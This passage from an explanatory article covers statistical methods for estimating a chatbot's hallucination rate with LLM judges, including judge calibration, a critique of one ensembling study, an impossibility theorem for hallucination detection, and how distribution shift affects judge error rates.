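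Balancing the sample by true label, with 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers, would raise the standard error of the company's Rogan–Gladen estimate from 0.032 to 0.038, because there would be fewer correct answers to measure the judge's false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten answers of each kind first, then choosing the split based on the judge's apparent errors.

Reviewers should also label the answers before seeing the judge's verdicts. Otherwise, they may repeat the judge's mistakes, which would make the gap between human and judge labels look too small. None of these methods can correct errors in the human labels. If reviewers miss a tenth of the hallucinations and make no other mistakes, the estimated hallucination rate will be a tenth too low, even with a random sample.

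### Calibrate, Don't Curate

The human labels are more informative when the cheap score tracks the truth more closely, so a company may gain by combining several judges into one score. If this raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.75, for example, the 200 labels would give about as precise an estimate as 460 labels used without the score. The company should fit the combination on labels other than these 200, since it will look more accurate on the answers used to fit it than on new ones.

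Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping nearly all the judges and using the labels to learn how far to trust each one. The usual advice is to keep only the most accurate judges. The experiments used four benchmarks in which judges choose the better of two responses, but none of these benchmarks tests hallucination detection.

Li used half of each benchmark's labels to fit the method and the other half to test it, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The main steps were:

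1. Each judge gets a weight of ln((right + 1)/(wrong + 1)), based on its record on the labelled pairs. A judge that is right on 70 of 100 pairs gets 0.83. One that is right on only 30 gets −0.83, so its vote counts in reverse.
2. The weighted votes add up to log odds, which the method converts into a probability p.
3. Beta calibration adjusts p to match how often the labels equal 1. It replaces the log odds with a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c, where a, b and c come from the labels.

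An optional last step turns the probability into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Li measured the results by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). It is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.69 for a constant forecast of 50%.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Five most accurate judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
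| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Before calibration, dropping weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, the top five had a score of 0.589 (lower is better) and 79.3% accuracy, while the full panel had a score of 1.224 and 73.9% accuracy. After calibration, the full panel beat the top three and the top five on every benchmark. Its only loss in the main comparisons was to the top ten on LLMBar, by less than 0.001. Keeping one judge from each of JudgeBench's nine model families also did worse than keeping all 38 judges (0.0185 against 0.0157). On RewardBench, the full panel needed 75 labels to reach a score of 0.01, while the top five needed more than 300.

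These results look too good. On JudgeBench, calibrating a simple majority vote raised its accuracy on the test pairs from 70.4% to 100%. But calibration mostly stretches or shifts a single score, and Li reports that it left the order of the pairs nearly unchanged (rank correlation 0.94). It could therefore do little more than move the cut-off between the two verdicts, which shouldn't be enough to correct every error in a vote that was wrong on about 30% of the pairs.

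The most likely explanation is that nearly all the labels had the same value. This could happen if the data recorded whether each judge was right instead of which response it chose, since the correct label would then always be 1. The calibrator would learn to predict 1 for everything and appear almost perfect. This explanation also fits the results of several more flexible methods, which scored 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the best possible score when probabilities can't exceed 0.999. Li attributes these scores to overfitting, but overfitting normally makes results on new data worse.

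If that explanation is right, the experiments provide almost no evidence about whether to keep weak judges. Li's theoretical argument is still sound. An extra judge can't make the best possible forecast worse, because the forecast doesn't have to use it, and a judge that is reliably wrong is as useful as one that is reliably right. But making that forecast requires knowing how every judge behaves, and 200 labels may be too few to learn this for a large panel.

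### Why the labels must include errors

Correct answers are usually easier to collect than hallucinated ones, but you can't use them to measure how many hallucinations a judge misses. Suppose the company had only correct answers for testing its judge. It would know that the judge's false-alarm rate is 10% and that it flags 20% of all answers, but not its recall. The hallucination rate would be 11% if the judge caught every hallucination, 25% if it caught half, and 50% if it caught 30%.

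In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about detectors in general. Their model has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector sees the true statements of the actual world one at a time, without knowing which world it is. It can also check whether an LLM would produce any given statement. The detector succeeds if, after some finite time, it is always right about whether the LLM produces any false statements.

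Detecting hallucinations from true statements alone is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the actual world from the same statements. Theorists have known since 1980 that few collections of worlds allow this. One collection that doesn't has statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world they are all true, and in each of the others only the first n are true, for some n. The LLM in this example produces every statement.

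Suppose the detector keeps seeing statement 1. It must eventually conclude that the LLM hallucinates, because statement 1 may be the only true one. Statement 2 then appears and keeps repeating, until the detector must draw the same conclusion again. If this goes on for ever, every statement turns out to be true, and the detector has been wrong infinitely often. (The paper's own example uses sets of multiples, such as all the even numbers. It doesn't work, because the smallest number in the set eventually appears and identifies it.)

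Karbasi and colleagues show that detection becomes possible for every such list of worlds if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. In the numbered example, the detector needs only the first such statement.

The theorem has limited practical relevance. It requires a detector to eventually become perfect, and its positive result assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label. It doesn't rule out detectors that beat chance without labelled errors, as SelfCheckGPT does, and it doesn't estimate how many labelled errors a real detector needs.

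### When the system or its users change

Labels collected in one month may not represent the next month's answers. Suppose the company keeps its 200 labels, and the judge's flag rate later rises. In one scenario, the chatbot's hallucination rate has risen from 14% to 25%. In another, the rate is still 14%, but users have started asking harder questions, and the judge now wrongly flags 15% of correct answers instead of 10%. The table shows what each method would report using the old labels.

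| | Chatbot becomes worse | Judge becomes worse |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 25% | 14% |
| Judge's flag rate | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Correction for judge error | 25% | 20% |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 22% | 19% |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 18% | 17% |

Of the three methods, only the correction for judge error gets the first scenario right, although it is the least precise on fresh labels. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it needs only the judge's error rates to stay the same. In the second scenario, those rates change, and it gives the worst estimate of the three. Which scenario has occurred can't be determined from the flag rate alone.

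Changes in users can affect the chatbot as well as the judge. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examined 192 real cases in which the prompts sent to a model changed over time or came from different users or regions. Performance dropped especially often when the user group or region changed.

Replacing the chatbot's model can also change the judge's error rates, even if the judge and the questions stay the same. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions from a difficult exam-style benchmark. The judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate, a standard measure of a test's quality, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the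 same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

Comparing the judge's quality on the two models can help detect problems with a shared correction, but it can miss some. On mathematics questions, the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends labelling some of each model's answers before assuming that one set of error rates fits both.

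For a chatbot in daily use, the equivalent is to keep checking new answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses prediction-powered estimates to do this kind of monitoring. If the company checked 200 new answers at random each month and used the best weight, the difference between two months' estimates would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. A rise from 14% to 25% would be obvious, but a rise to 17% could easily be chance.
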